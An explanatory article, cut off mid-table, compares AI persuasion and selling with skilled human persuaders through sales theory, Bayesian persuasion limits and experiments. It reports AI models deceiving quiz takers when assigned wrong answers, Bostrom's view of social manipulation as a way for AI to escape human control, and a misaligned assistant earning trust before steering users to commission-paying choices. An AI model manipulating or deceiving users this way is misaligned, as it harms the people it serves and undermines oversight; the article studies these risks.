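# AI persuasion and selling compared with the best human persuaders

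## What it means to sell better than the best people

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe, want or do. Selling is persuasion aimed at a purchase. Large language models are programs that have learned to produce text by training on vast amounts of it. Chatbots that run on these models can hold a sales conversation, and researchers have begun to compare them with skilled people.

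Whether an AI could sell better than the best human depends on what is being compared. A salesperson does several different jobs, and a system may do one very well and another badly. "The best human" could mean a competent professional or the top seller in ten thousand. A seller's revenue also depends on how many people they can reach, so a mediocre seller with a huge audience can outsell a gifted one.

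In an October 2023 social media post, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman forecast that AI would be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", as Lee (2023) reported in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*. Altman did not define "superhuman persuasion", but on a narrow reading the forecast has held up. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that the most capable models out-persuaded champion debaters and professional fundraisers in text conversations. They did not test experienced salespeople, who they acknowledge might do better.

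### Persuasion, manipulation and superintelligence

Writers on AI differ in how broadly they define "persuasion". *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) uses the word only for changing minds by giving reasons that people can inspect and reject. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research group Forethought, includes almost everything, such as deception, relationship-building, hijacking attention and even discovering new ideologies. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) takes a middle position and includes both manipulation and rational persuasion, which works through relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence.

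Persuasion here means changing what someone believes, wants or does through communication, by fair or unfair means. This broad definition suits selling best because real sales talk mixes the two. It excludes coercion, because a listener can in principle resist persuasion, whereas a threat of violence leaves them nothing to weigh up.

Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or by bypassing or exploiting weaknesses in their judgement. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes three main families of theory, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Each has trouble with obvious cases. Most people would call a teenager manipulative for nagging a parent for a new phone, though the teenager tricks nobody. Graphic pictures of smoking damage work on the emotions,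 yet few people would call them manipulative. A definition that joins alternatives with "or", like the one the philosopher Joel Rudinow gave in 1978, covers more of the cases. It does not explain what deception and pressure have in common, but that seems acceptable when the aim is to sort sales tactics.

A superintelligent AI is a system that outperforms the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of this definition in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), and included social skills among the areas where such an intellect would be much better than any person. By definition, then, a superintelligent AI would be better than the best salesperson at the parts of selling that depend on thinking and social skill. How much more it would sell remains open, since sales also depend on what buyers need, what they can pay and whom they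 are willing to listen to.

### Where fair persuasion ends in a sales conversation

Suppose a student writes to an online shop about a laptop. When the seller asks what she needs, she says she will use it for essays and video calls, it has to last three years, and she can spend £600. The seller recommends a model at £550. She objects that another shop has a laptop for £400, and the seller replies that the cheaper one has half the memory and will slow down when she has a video call and twenty documents open. If the seller's claim is true, everything so far is rational persuasion. The student knows the seller wants her money, but she can check the claim and walk away.

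Now the seller offers the student a three-year repair plan for £120. Suppose one in ten of these laptops needs a repair in that time, at a cost of £150, so the plan saves her £15 on average. A seller who gives her those figures, and adds that some people like the certainty anyway, is persuading fairly and will probably not sell the plan. Another seller leaves out the figures and describes the laptop dying the night before her dissertation is due. The story isn't a lie, but it makes a one-in-ten risk feel likely, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes heightening a fear to change somebody's choice among its everyday examples of manipulation. If the seller also falsely claims that the price goes up at midnight, he is deceiving her.

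Some moves are harder to classify as either legitimate persuasion or manipulation. "Nine in ten of these laptops never need a repair" and "one in ten breaks down" report the same fact, and the seller has to say one of them first. Patients seem more willing to accept an operation when they hear that 90% survive it than when they hear that 10% die, and philosophers disagree about whether a surgeon who deliberately chooses the survival figure manipulates the patient. In a similar dispute over advertising, Tom Beauchamp and Roger Crisp argued in the 1980s that advertising that conveys no information can manipulate people, while Robert Arrington thought that it very seldom does. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in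 the same session.

The method separates the two, whatever the seller's purpose. The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* quotes Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind, who mentions persuading people to eat better as a good use of influence. A seller could do that honestly or by frightening them. Honest methods can also end badly, as when the student follows good advice and later finds that her course requires software the laptop cannot run.

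The dissertation story and the false deadline may well raise sales. If they do, a test of AI against human sellers that counts only sales will favour whichever side is more willing to use them. A fair comparison therefore has to fix the permitted tactics for both sides or report which tactics each side used.

### The stages of a sale

Sales training has split the job into steps for about a century. Moncrief and Marshall (2005) call the traditional seven steps perhaps the oldest framework in the field and describe how each has since shifted from the seller's needs towards the customer's. *The Seven Steps of Selling*, an open textbook from eCampusOntario, lists them as prospecting, preparation, approach, presentation, objections, closing and follow-up. Prospecting means finding possible buyers, called leads, and working out which of them are real prospects. Other course notes, such as UT Tyler's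 *Steps in the Sales Process*, make the discovery of needs a separate step. Separating the stages by what an observer could count makes it easier to compare human sellers with AI.

| Stage | What the seller has to do | What an observer could count |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a prospect | Find likely buyers and get a message to them | People who receive the message |
| Earning attention | Get them to reply or stay on the line | Share who engage |
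| Finding out needs | Ask questions and understand the answers | Needs correctly identified |
| Recommending | Match a product to those needs | Recommendations that fit |
| Answering objections | Deal with doubts, or learn of a new need from them | Buyers who continue after objecting |
| Closing | Ask for the sale and agree a next step | Share who buy, book or sign up |
| Keeping the customer | Follow up, fix problems, sell again | Returns, cancellations, repeat purchases |

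An AI may outperform people at one stage of selling and fail at the next. Software can easily contact a hundred thousand people, which no human seller can do, but getting their attention is harder. Simon considers persuasiveness the easy part, getting attention difficult, and changing a view someone already holds harder still. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that one campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections used chatbots for text messages and got a reply from only 1.7% of the voters it targeted. Businesses may face the same problem. Gupta (2026), in *Dear Sir or Madam, please ignore the nine emails*, reports a survey in which 77% of sellers and sales managers credited AI with better results in prospecting, while a first meeting now takes six to ten attempts at contact, up from one to five in 2018. A sales-training firm ran the survey, which cannot show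 that AI caused the change. Still, buyers have good reason to read fewer messages if every seller can send an unlimited number.

Laboratory experiments on persuasion mostly begin after this point. The participants have agreed to take part for pay, and the persuader already knows which position to argue for. These experiments most closely resemble the part of a sale where the seller answers objections. They provide little evidence about whether a system can get a stranger to reply, or notice that a customer has asked for the wrong product.

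*Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025), a talk on work at the UK AI Security Institute, treats relationship-seeking as a separate kind of influence from persuasion and deception. In the institute's long-running studies, people came to seek more AI companionship while enjoying it less. If the same happens in commerce, a high rate of return visits would be poor evidence that an AI seller had served its customers well.

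### The ladder of comparison

"Better than people" needs a statement of which people. Linch proposes four rough levels for persuasion:

- the median human;
- the median professional at their own task, such as a salesperson making sales or a diplomat negotiating;
- the peak human, such as Henry Kissinger or Zhou Enlai in diplomacy;
- genuinely superhuman persuasion, meaningfully better than any of these in several important respects.

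Linch's tentative guess places current AI between the median human and the median professional, though with the very broad definition of persuasion given above.

As examples of peak performers, Linch names Bill Clinton for political conversation in person and Donald Trump for television and tweets. Neither would be expected to do as well in the other's medium. The best-human baseline, meaning the performance of the most skilled people, therefore depends on the task and the medium. An AI could exceed it when selling mobile phone contracts by typed chat and still be far below it when selling cars in a showroom.

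The best sellers are difficult to identify because sales figures mix skill with luck and the quality of the leads. If fifty equally skilled salespeople each speak to 200 customers and have a 5% chance of selling to each one, they will make ten sales on average, with a standard deviation of about three. The luckiest of the fifty will typically make about seventeen sales and seem 70% better than the average colleague, despite being equally skilled. To get a true best-human baseline, a study has to select top performers using one set of customers and measure them again on another.

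### Skill per conversation and total sales

Skill in a conversation and total influence are different quantities. Political scientists have long split persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, complain that nearly all research on AI persuasion measures acceptance among people who have already received the message. For a seller the same idea gives a simple identity:

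sales = people reached × share who engage × conversion rate among them

The conversion rate is the share of people who buy, book or sign up. Suppose a good human seller reaches 1,000 people, one in ten engages, and 20% of those buy. The human makes 20 sales. If an AI seller converts only 10% in conversation, half the human's rate, but reaches 100,000 people and one in ten engages, it makes 1,000 sales, fifty times as many as the human.

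The example's weak point is its assumption that engagement holds steady as reach grows. If only 1% of the AI's audience engages, its lead shrinks from fifty times to five. At 0.2%, the two sellers sell equally well. Chen and colleagues ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered people a dollar to talk with a chatbot about a political issue. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 held a conversation in which they made at least two statements, a little under 0.9%. Counting every conversation in which the person wrote anything, each cost about $2.64. Nearly all of that was spent on getting the person to talk, and the AI's side of the conversation accounted for five cents.

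They then scaled the figures up to 130 million American adults, half the country's total. That gave 1.1 million conversations and, if each conversation raised the chance of support by five percentage points, about 57,000 votes. The campaign would have changed the minds of roughly one in 2,300 of the adults it reached, mainly because engagement, the middle term of the identity, was so low.

### How experiments measure persuasion

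The five percentage points in that calculation are a persuasive effect, not a conversion rate, which also counts customers who would have bought anyway. If 10% of the people who talk to a seller buy, and 7% of similar people buy when nobody talks to them, the seller's persuasive effect is three percentage points. An AI that messages loyal customers just before they reorder could have a very high conversion rate while causing almost no sales.

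Experiments measure persuasion against a control group, made up of people chosen at random not to receive it. The persuasive effect is the difference between the groups in average change in attitude or behaviour, in percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues had their control group chat with an AI about a neutral topic, so that the experience of chatting would not explain the difference. If agreement with a policy rises by nine points after a persuasive conversation and by two after a neutral one, the persuasive effect is seven points.

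Any such figure is uncertain, since another sample of people would have given a slightly different one. A 95% confidence interval is the range of effect sizes compatible with the data, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repeated experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated AI's lead over elite debaters at 4.6 points, with an interval from 3.1 to 6.1. The whole interval is above zero, so chance alone would rarely produce a lead this large. When they compared coached debaters with an AI that had to write as slowly and briefly as the debaters did, the difference was 0.0 points, with an interval from -1.7 to 1.6. This doesn't prove that the two were equal, because the interval is also compatible with either side leading by a point and a half.

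People who drop out cause a subtler problem. Suppose a shop randomly assigns 1,000 customers to an AI seller and 1,000 to human sellers. In the AI group, 400 hang up when they hear a machine, and 60 of the remaining 600 buy. In the human group, 100 hang up, and 72 of the remaining 900 buy. Among customers who stayed on the line, the AI converted 10% and the humans 8%. But the customers who stayed with the AI were perhaps the keenest to buy, and the shop lost the others. The intention-to-treat effect avoids this bias by comparing everyone assigned to each kind of seller, whether or not they stayed. By that measure, the AI sold to 6.0% and the humans to 7.2%, which puts the AI 1.2 percentage points behind.

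Even that result would be uncertain. With 1,000 customers on each side, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.4 points behind to 1.0 ahead, and the shop would need about 3,300 on each side for the interval around the same difference to exclude zero. Because sales are rare, a trial with real customers has to be large to distinguish a slightly worse seller from an equal one.

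## Theoretical arguments about the limits of persuasion

Even a very large trial can test only AI sellers that already exist. Whether a superintelligent one would sell far more than the best human depends on how much it is possible to improve on the best human, and so far people have mostly approached that question by argument. Some tasks leave hardly any room for improvement. A superintelligence could not beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, because the game is a draw when both sides play well, but computers surpassed the best humans at chess long ago.

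### The case for a large advantage

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom lists social manipulation among six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the chapter on these superpowers, explains that an AI could use social manipulation to escape human control, win support and steer what people do. An AI that lacked this skill but was good at AI research might develop it for itself. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI seller would need much less skill, because it only has to outdo other sellers.

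Bostrom assumes that a large gain in intelligence brings a correspondingly large gain in power. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that brains had grown enormously before humans appeared, without a matching gain in power. Bostrom likens the gap between a superintelligence and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse, and Davis asks whether an elephant and a mouse might be a better comparison. An elephant's brain is far bigger than a mouse's, but that gives the elephant no particular influence over what mice do.

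One ability that could help an AI outsell the best human salespeople is searching through many possible replies. When a customer objects to the price, a human has a second or two to find a reply, while an AI could draft a thousand and send the one it rates highest. If the persuasive effects of the replies follow a bell curve, the best of a thousand will on average be 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.5 for the best of ten. Drafting a million replies instead of a thousand adds only another 1.6. The AI also has to recognise the best reply. If the correlation between its ratings and the real effects is only 0.3, its pick from a thousand will on average be about one standard deviation above the mean.

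Search also helps only as much as wording matters. If a reply one standard deviation more persuasive than average raises sales by a tenth of a percentage point, the best of a million replies raises them by about half a point. Hackenburg and colleagues note that pieces of online content differ far more in how many people see them than in how much they persuade each viewer, which suggests the gains from better wording could be modest.

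Another advantage of an AI is that it could remember every conversation, while a salesperson forgets most of them. It could draw on its conversations with every earlier customer who raised the same objection, and build up trust with returning customers. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay from early 2026, expects people to rely on an AI because its advice has so often been good, and then to miss the one false claim among many true ones. It argues that a salesman trying to convince someone is therefore the wrong picture of AI persuasion. For example, a shopping assistant that has found a customer the cheapest flight forty times might then recommend a hotel that pays it commission. The argument assumes that the customer keeps returning to the same system. It also requires the seller to give honest advice nearly all the time, which limits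 how often it can profit from misleading customers.

An AI might also build a model of the individual buyer. In a discussion of the LessWrong essay *Slightly super persuasion will do*, one commenter argues that an AI with an accurate enough simulation of a person could try many arguments on it, then use the one that works. Another thinks the human mind is too messy for well-chosen arguments to be a large part of persuasion, but has no counterargument to the simulation idea. The simulation would have to be accurate about the particular buyer, including things she has never typed.

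AI sellers could also learn by trial and error. Suppose one opening line sells to 5.1% of customers and another to 5.0%. To have a good chance of detecting the difference, a seller would have to use each line on about 750,000 people. No human salesperson will ever speak to that many customers, but a large retailer's chatbot could. Fifty such improvements would double the conversion rate, provided that they add up and that customers keep reacting the same way once every shop uses the same lines. Companies have a strong incentive to try this. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts annual spending on digital advertising at hundreds of billions of dollars, and advertisers get feedback quickly.

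Even without any new technique, an AI might beat the best human by combining the styles of many. Suppose ten great salespeople can each sell to 20% of customers, and that whether a customer would buy from one is independent of whether they would buy from the others. Then 89% of customers would buy from at least one of the ten, and an AI that always chose the right style could sell to all of them. But if the same 20% would buy from any of the ten, because they were ready to buy anyway, combining the styles wouldn't increase sales. Much of the disagreement about superhuman selling is about which of these cases is closer to the truth.

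Evolution seems to support arguments both for and against a limit on how far AI could surpass human persuaders. Persuading other people has probably long affected reproductive success, so human minds may already be good at it in a way that they are not good at mathematics. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which treats superhuman persuasion as a way for a rogue AI to gain influence, grants that humans have some defences against manipulation by one another. But those defences developed against other people, and it is hard to say how well they would work against an AI.

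### A ceiling for buyers who reason perfectly

In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford argues that language models persuade as people do, by citing evidence and making arguments, and that no "Words of Power" unlock a listener's mind. If he is right, the limit on AI persuasion depends on how much information alone can change what people do.

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out exactly how far a persuader can move someone who updates her beliefs by the rules of probability and knows that he has an agenda. In their example, a prosecutor tries to convince a judge who knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor can get her to convict 60% of defendants by choosing the investigation that best serves his case, even though he honestly reports whatever it finds.

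The same numbers can apply to a sale. Suppose 100 people are considering an online Spanish course. It would benefit 30 of them, but they don't know which 30. The gain to someone who benefits equals the loss to someone who doesn't, so each person buys only if she is at least 50% sure that the course would benefit her. The seller earns the same from every sale. He can't change the course or the price, but he can offer a free quiz and decide how to score it. He publishes the scoring rule and reports every result truthfully.

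Without a quiz, everyone is 30% sure and nobody buys. With a quiz that identifies exactly who would benefit, 30 people buy. The seller can do better by making the quiz more lenient, so that it passes all 30 people who would benefit and also 30 of the 70 who wouldn't:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would benefit | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Would not benefit | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

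A customer who passes can work out from the published rule that half of those who pass will benefit. She is then exactly 50% sure that she will, so she buys, and the seller makes 60 sales.

He can't make more. Let *q* be the share of people who buy. Every buyer is at least 50% sure, and because the buyers reason correctly from a rule they know, their confidence is right on average. At least half of them must therefore benefit, so the people who both buy and benefit make up at least 0.5*q* of the total. Only 0.3 of the total would benefit at all. So 0.5*q* ≤ 0.3, which gives *q* ≤ 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. In general:

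highest possible share of sales = share who would benefit ÷ confidence needed to buy

Under a constraint that Kamenica and Gentzkow call Bayes plausibility, buyers' beliefs after hearing from the seller must average out to the belief they started with, however the seller communicates. The seller can therefore raise some buyers' confidence only by lowering that of others. For example, if 100 buyers start out 30% sure and 60 of them end up 50% sure, the other 40 must end up 0% sure.

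The seller's skill is not in the formula, but it matters below the ceiling, because a seller who understands the customers poorly can't write the ideal quiz. If his best quiz sorts only 80% of each group correctly, he can make about 50 sales. A superintelligent seller might write a perfect quiz and make the other ten sales, but no further improvement in wording, timing or charm would sell another course. A different kind of conversation wouldn't help either, because Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that their persuader does at least as well as he would in any other form of communication with the same listener, including forms where he can hide facts or lie.

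Experience and knowledge of the individual also affect how close a persuader gets to the ceiling. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (Rosenthal, 2025) studies an inexperienced prosecutor who doesn't know how common guilt is, although the judge does. Similarly, the seller of the Spanish course might believe it would benefit 40 people when the real number is 30. His quiz will then be too lenient. About 77 people will pass, but only 39% of them would benefit, so nobody will buy. Robertson gives the judge a stronger dislike of convicting the innocent and shows that the prosecutor can still gain from persuasion, but not if he underestimates how strong that dislike is. Likewise, if buyers dislike wasting money so much that they need to be 60% sure the course would benefit them, the ceiling drops to 50 sales, and a quiz designed for less cautious buyers will sell nothing. An AI with millions of past conversations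 would make fewer such mistakes.

Perfect reasoning does not guarantee these buyers a good deal. Thirty of the 60 gain from the course and 30 lose by the same amount, so as a group they are no better off than if they had never met the seller. A quiz that identified exactly who would benefit would have given them the 30 gains without the losses. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a car salesman who tells certain kinds of customer not to buy. This honesty makes the others trust him, ideally just enough to buy, and he gets all the benefit that the information creates.

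### Selling past the ceiling

Suppose the seller makes 80 sales anyway. At most 30 of the 80 buyers (37.5%) can benefit, yet each was at least 50% sure they would. The buyers must therefore have been overconfident by at least 12.5 percentage points on average. If all 100 buy, their average overconfidence is at least 20 points.

The seller could deceive buyers outright by publishing the rule in the table and then secretly passing everybody. He could also cause this without saying anything false. A shop with 1,000 customer reviews can display the ten best. A buyer who knows how the shop chose them will learn almost nothing, since nearly any product has ten happy customers out of a thousand, but one who takes them as typical will become far too confident. According to the essay on misaligned AIs, AI persuasion will probably often work like this, by highlighting some evidence and ignoring the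 rest. In both cases the extra sales come from manipulation, because the seller either deceives buyers or exploits a weakness in their judgement. So as long as a seller can change only beliefs, the most extreme feats of persuasion have to be manipulative.

This conclusion depends on the 30% being the true share. If buyers think a product suits 30% of people when it actually suits 60%, an honest seller could sell to all of those buyers by correcting the mistake.

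A seller can also exceed the ceiling by changing the deal. If the seller refunded unhappy customers 57% of their loss, people would need only 30% confidence to buy, and all 100 would buy without any quiz. Kamenica (2019) lists three ways to influence behaviour: changing incentives (as the refund does), making an action easier, and providing information. A real AI seller could use all three, so a test of how well it persuades has to hold the price and terms fixed.

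In the LessWrong post *Bayesian Persuasion?* (2022), the economist Karthik Tadepalli asked whether the model could help people learn from persuasive AI. One reply was that the model assumes the expert is truthful, whereas getting an AI to be truthful is the much bigger challenge. Another was that an AI might cause people to do something other than update their beliefs correctly. Both replies correctly identify limits of the model, though neither refutes it. They describe ways an AI could sell more than the model's ceiling allows.

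### Suspicion, attention and money

Real buyers seldom see anything like a published scoring rule, but they do have a rough knowledge of how selling works. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) describe how people build up ideas about sellers' goals and tactics, and use them to cope with persuasion attempts. According to the model's change-of-meaning principle, people respond quite differently to an action once they recognise it as a tactic (*Notes on Friestad & Wright (1994)*). A shop assistant's compliment about a coat means less to a customer who realises that the assistant works on commission. If so, persuasion partly limits itself, because the harder a seller visibly pushes, the more buyers discount what they hear.

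The defence works only when people notice the motive. *Persuasion and attitude change*, a set of online notes, summarises work by Campbell and Kirmani (2000), who found that noticing depends on how readily the motive comes to mind and how much mental capacity a person has to spare. A tired customer chatting with a friendly assistant may have little capacity to spare, and the motive may not come readily to mind.

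Suspicion also seems to remove only part of the effect. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans discussed a mistaken economic belief with ChatGPT, which argued for the view most economists hold. In the control group, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a five-point scale. Among participants who first read a strong warning that ChatGPT was biased against their political party, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). These participants also wrote more and argued back more. The researchers had instructed ChatGPT to stay truthful, so its arguments were often worth listening to even if people distrusted it. A warning about a dishonest seller might do more. Labelling a message as AI-written may do less, since Hackenburg and colleagues report that earlier research has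 not found such labels to reduce persuasion. Field experiments are needed to test whether they reduce sales.

People may already be guarded against clever arguments, and could become more so. One of the opening quotations in Kokotajlo's *Persuasion Tools* (2020) raises the question of whether most people already live in a world where taking arguments at face value is a security vulnerability. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that people might become more stubborn and sceptical if AI can argue well for anything. This would be bad for sellers, because a buyer who ignores every message goes back to being 30% sure and buys nothing. The best reply is that someone who refuses all AI advice also loses the cheap flights and correct diagnoses it can provide, and may fall behind people who accept it. That reply is strong for a general assistant but much weaker for a shop's own chatbot,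 which few people need.

A buyer's attention limits a seller however good the arguments are, since a buyer who reads 200 words will not be moved by the 5,000 left unread. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) raises the possibility that the long, information-dense conversations in which AI is most persuasive are also among the hardest to achieve outside the laboratory. An assistant that people consult every day largely avoids this problem because its users start the conversation themselves.

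Budgets limit all sellers together more than they limit any one of them. If every seller became twice as persuasive, a household with £400 a month left after essentials still couldn't spend £800 a month for long, even with a credit card. But a seller who now gets £4 of that £400 could in principle get a hundred times as much by taking sales from the others. A very persuasive AI could therefore make one company rich while total spending barely changes.

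### Changing what people want

Fixed needs seem to be a firmer limit on persuasion. A family with a working boiler does not need another, and even the best salesperson will not normally sell them one.

But wants are less fixed than needs, and in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model persuasion changes only beliefs. If a seller could make people care so much about speaking Spanish that a 30% chance of success seemed worth the money, all 100 would buy the course without making a mistake in reasoning, and the ceiling would not apply. Similarly, someone who was happy with her phone last week and now longs for a newer one may have no false beliefs about either phone.

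There is some evidence that people can change what others want. In the discussion of *Slightly super persuasion will do*, a commenter points out that cult leaders often seem to change their members' values, whereas ordinary persuaders appeal to values people already have. The commenter's example is Charles Manson, who used drugs and power games as well as words. This supports the claim that wants can change a great deal, but it is weak evidence that a sales chat could change them. An AI companion that someone talks to every evening for a year could more plausibly do so. New wants need not harm the buyer, since plenty of people are glad that someone talked them into learning a language.

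### The distance from the ideal buyer

For beliefs, at least, the dispute depends on how badly real buyers misjudge what sellers show them. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that if persuasion systematically harms the people it targets, those people are probably not reasoning perfectly. A researcher could measure buyers' misjudgment by asking them how sure they are that a product will suit them, then checking months later how many it did suit.

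The ceiling on sales depends heavily on how overconfident buyers are. If buyers of the Spanish course are overconfident by five percentage points, so that people who feel 50% sure are right only 45% of the time, the ceiling rises from 60 sales to about 67. If they are overconfident by 20 points, it rises to 100. Theory can't establish which is nearer the truth, and overconfidence may well differ between a first-time buyer of insurance and someone choosing the same coffee for the tenth year.

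## Experiments that set AI against skilled human persuaders

If the most skilled people already persuaded about as well as possible, no AI could beat them by much. Researchers can test this by giving an AI and a skilled person the same task with the same kind of listener and comparing how persuasive each one is.

People won the early contests. Hackenburg and colleagues note that an autonomous debating system described in *Nature* in 2021 could not match the rhetorical performance of professional debaters. Large language models caught up within about four years, first with ordinary people and then with experts.

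### A quiz with true and false advice

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, ran a contest in which both the persuaders and the people they were persuading had money at stake. (The study is often cited under the name of Philipp Schoenegger, a joint first author.) They recruited 1,242 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Of these, 888 took a quiz of ten two-choice questions, some trivia and some forecasts, and earned a bonus for correct answers.

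Of the quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader, and 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for either the right or the wrong answer. Human persuaders earned a bonus whenever the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for. The quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI, and that its advice might or might not help.

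Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, and the answer a human persuader argued for 59.9% of the time. The difference was 7.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.7 to 10.6. Neither rate is a persuasive effect, because somebody working alone would often have chosen the same answer anyway. The results for accuracy are more informative, since they include people who had no persuader:

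| Quiz takers | Correct answers | Change from working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 70.2% | |
| Claude argued for the right answer | 82.4% | +12.2 points |
| A person argued for the right answer | 78.0% | +7.8 points |
| Claude argued for the wrong answer | 55.1% | −15.1 points |
| A person argued for the wrong answer | 62.4% | −7.8 points |

Claude therefore raised people's accuracy more than human persuaders did when it was truthful, and lowered it more when it was deceptive. Its lead over human persuaders was larger when it was deceptive, but this is weak evidence that it is especially good at deception because, as Liu and colleagues point out, people who get 70% right on their own have much more room to get worse than to get better.

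Claude's advantage over the human persuaders shrank during the quiz. It started at about 13 points and fell by about one point with each further question, which would leave it at roughly four by the tenth. The human persuaders did equally well throughout. Most of Claude's decline came on questions where it argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80% sure of a right answer while Claude argued against it, their compliance with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference.

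Liu and colleagues had not planned these last analyses, and answering ten questions in one sitting is not much like visiting a shop ten times. Still, people seem to notice when an AI has argued confidently for something false, and then trust it less about other things, which is a problem for a dishonest AI seller that depends on returning customers.

A second experiment used DeepSeek v3, a model from a Chinese company. People complied with it 62.6% of the time, compared with 59.3% for human persuaders on the same types of question, a difference that chance could easily explain. DeepSeek still misled people more often than the human persuaders did. The comparison between DeepSeek and humans is weaker than the one with Claude because the human results came from the first experiment, so quiz takers weren't randomly assigned to DeepSeek or a human.

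The human persuaders in these experiments had a reason to try hard, but they were not experts. They came from the same pool as the quiz takers and wrote an average of 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70. The quiz shows that a 2024 model could beat ordinary people with a modest incentive, who are a weaker comparison group than skilled persuaders.

### Seven studies with an average of zero

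Even so, at the end of 2025 the research as a whole still seemed to show little difference between AI and human persuaders. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) averaged the results of seven studies with 17,422 participants, including the quiz with Claude, and gave more weight to the more precise studies. AI was more persuasive than people by 0.02 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If the true difference is 0.02, a randomly chosen person who met the AI would be more persuaded than a randomly chosen person who met the human about 50.6% of the time.

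The results varied widely around the average. About three-quarters of the variation between them was more than chance would produce, which suggests that the studies were measuring rather different things. Seven of the twelve comparisons used a single written message, so the AI could not answer objections. Five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old by 2025. Two asked people how effective a message seemed, not whether it changed their minds. Only the quiz measured what people did.

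When Hölbling and colleagues added the studies one by one in date order, the average at first favored humans, then drifted to about zero. Better AI models could explain this, but so could the move from single messages to conversations. To separate the two, they used a statistical model that accounted for the AI used, the format and the topic, and found that AI did better in conversations than in single messages. But the statistical model had five predictors and only twelve results to explain, and it also ranked the GPT-3 family above GPT-4, which is hard to believe. Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may fit noise.

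The meta-analysis's search for studies ended in May 2025. Parity between AI and human persuaders was probably a fair summary of the experiments up to then, but it was never good evidence of a limit on how persuasive AI could become. By the time the meta-analysis appeared in December, Hackenburg and colleagues had been testing newer models against much stronger human opponents for about two months.

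### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people. They released a draft in June 2026 and a revised version in November. They filed their analysis plan for each experiment before collecting any data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

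In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten British policies on three scales from 0 to 100. The policies included keeping the monarchy, raising the state pension age and banning social media for under-16s, and each statement also mentioned a downside. The software then connected them to an AI persuader, a human persuader, or a control chat in which ChatGPT-4o discussed a neutral topic. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human. The two sides took turns writing, with up to ten messages each, and the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Participants then rated the policy again.

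The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They were instructed to focus on giving information, because this had worked best in earlier research.

The researchers recruited the human persuaders in several ways:

- **Random laypeople** were a sample of Prolific workers chosen to resemble the British population. The best tenth received a £10 bonus.
- **Selected laypeople** came from a tournament in which 1,154 people held 9,475 conversations over three weeks. The researchers invited roughly the top tenth to face the AI.
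- **Elite debaters** had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four had been world champions and eleven continental champions, and on average they had competed for almost nine years.
- **Professional canvassers** worked for a British fundraising firm. The typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations with members of the public.

The debaters also voted on which policies to argue for, and every other group had to use the debaters' choices. The top four persuaders in each expert group won prizes of £1,000, £750, £500 and £250. Selected laypeople and debaters could earn more for each conversation, with the rate set so that anyone who persuaded as well as the AI earned £15. The debaters averaged about £8.50.

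The table shows each group's persuasive effect compared with the control chat, and the AI's lead over that group with its 95% confidence interval. The last row shows the debaters' results when they returned after coaching.

| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
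| Selected laypeople | 87 | £24 | 4 days' notice, about 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
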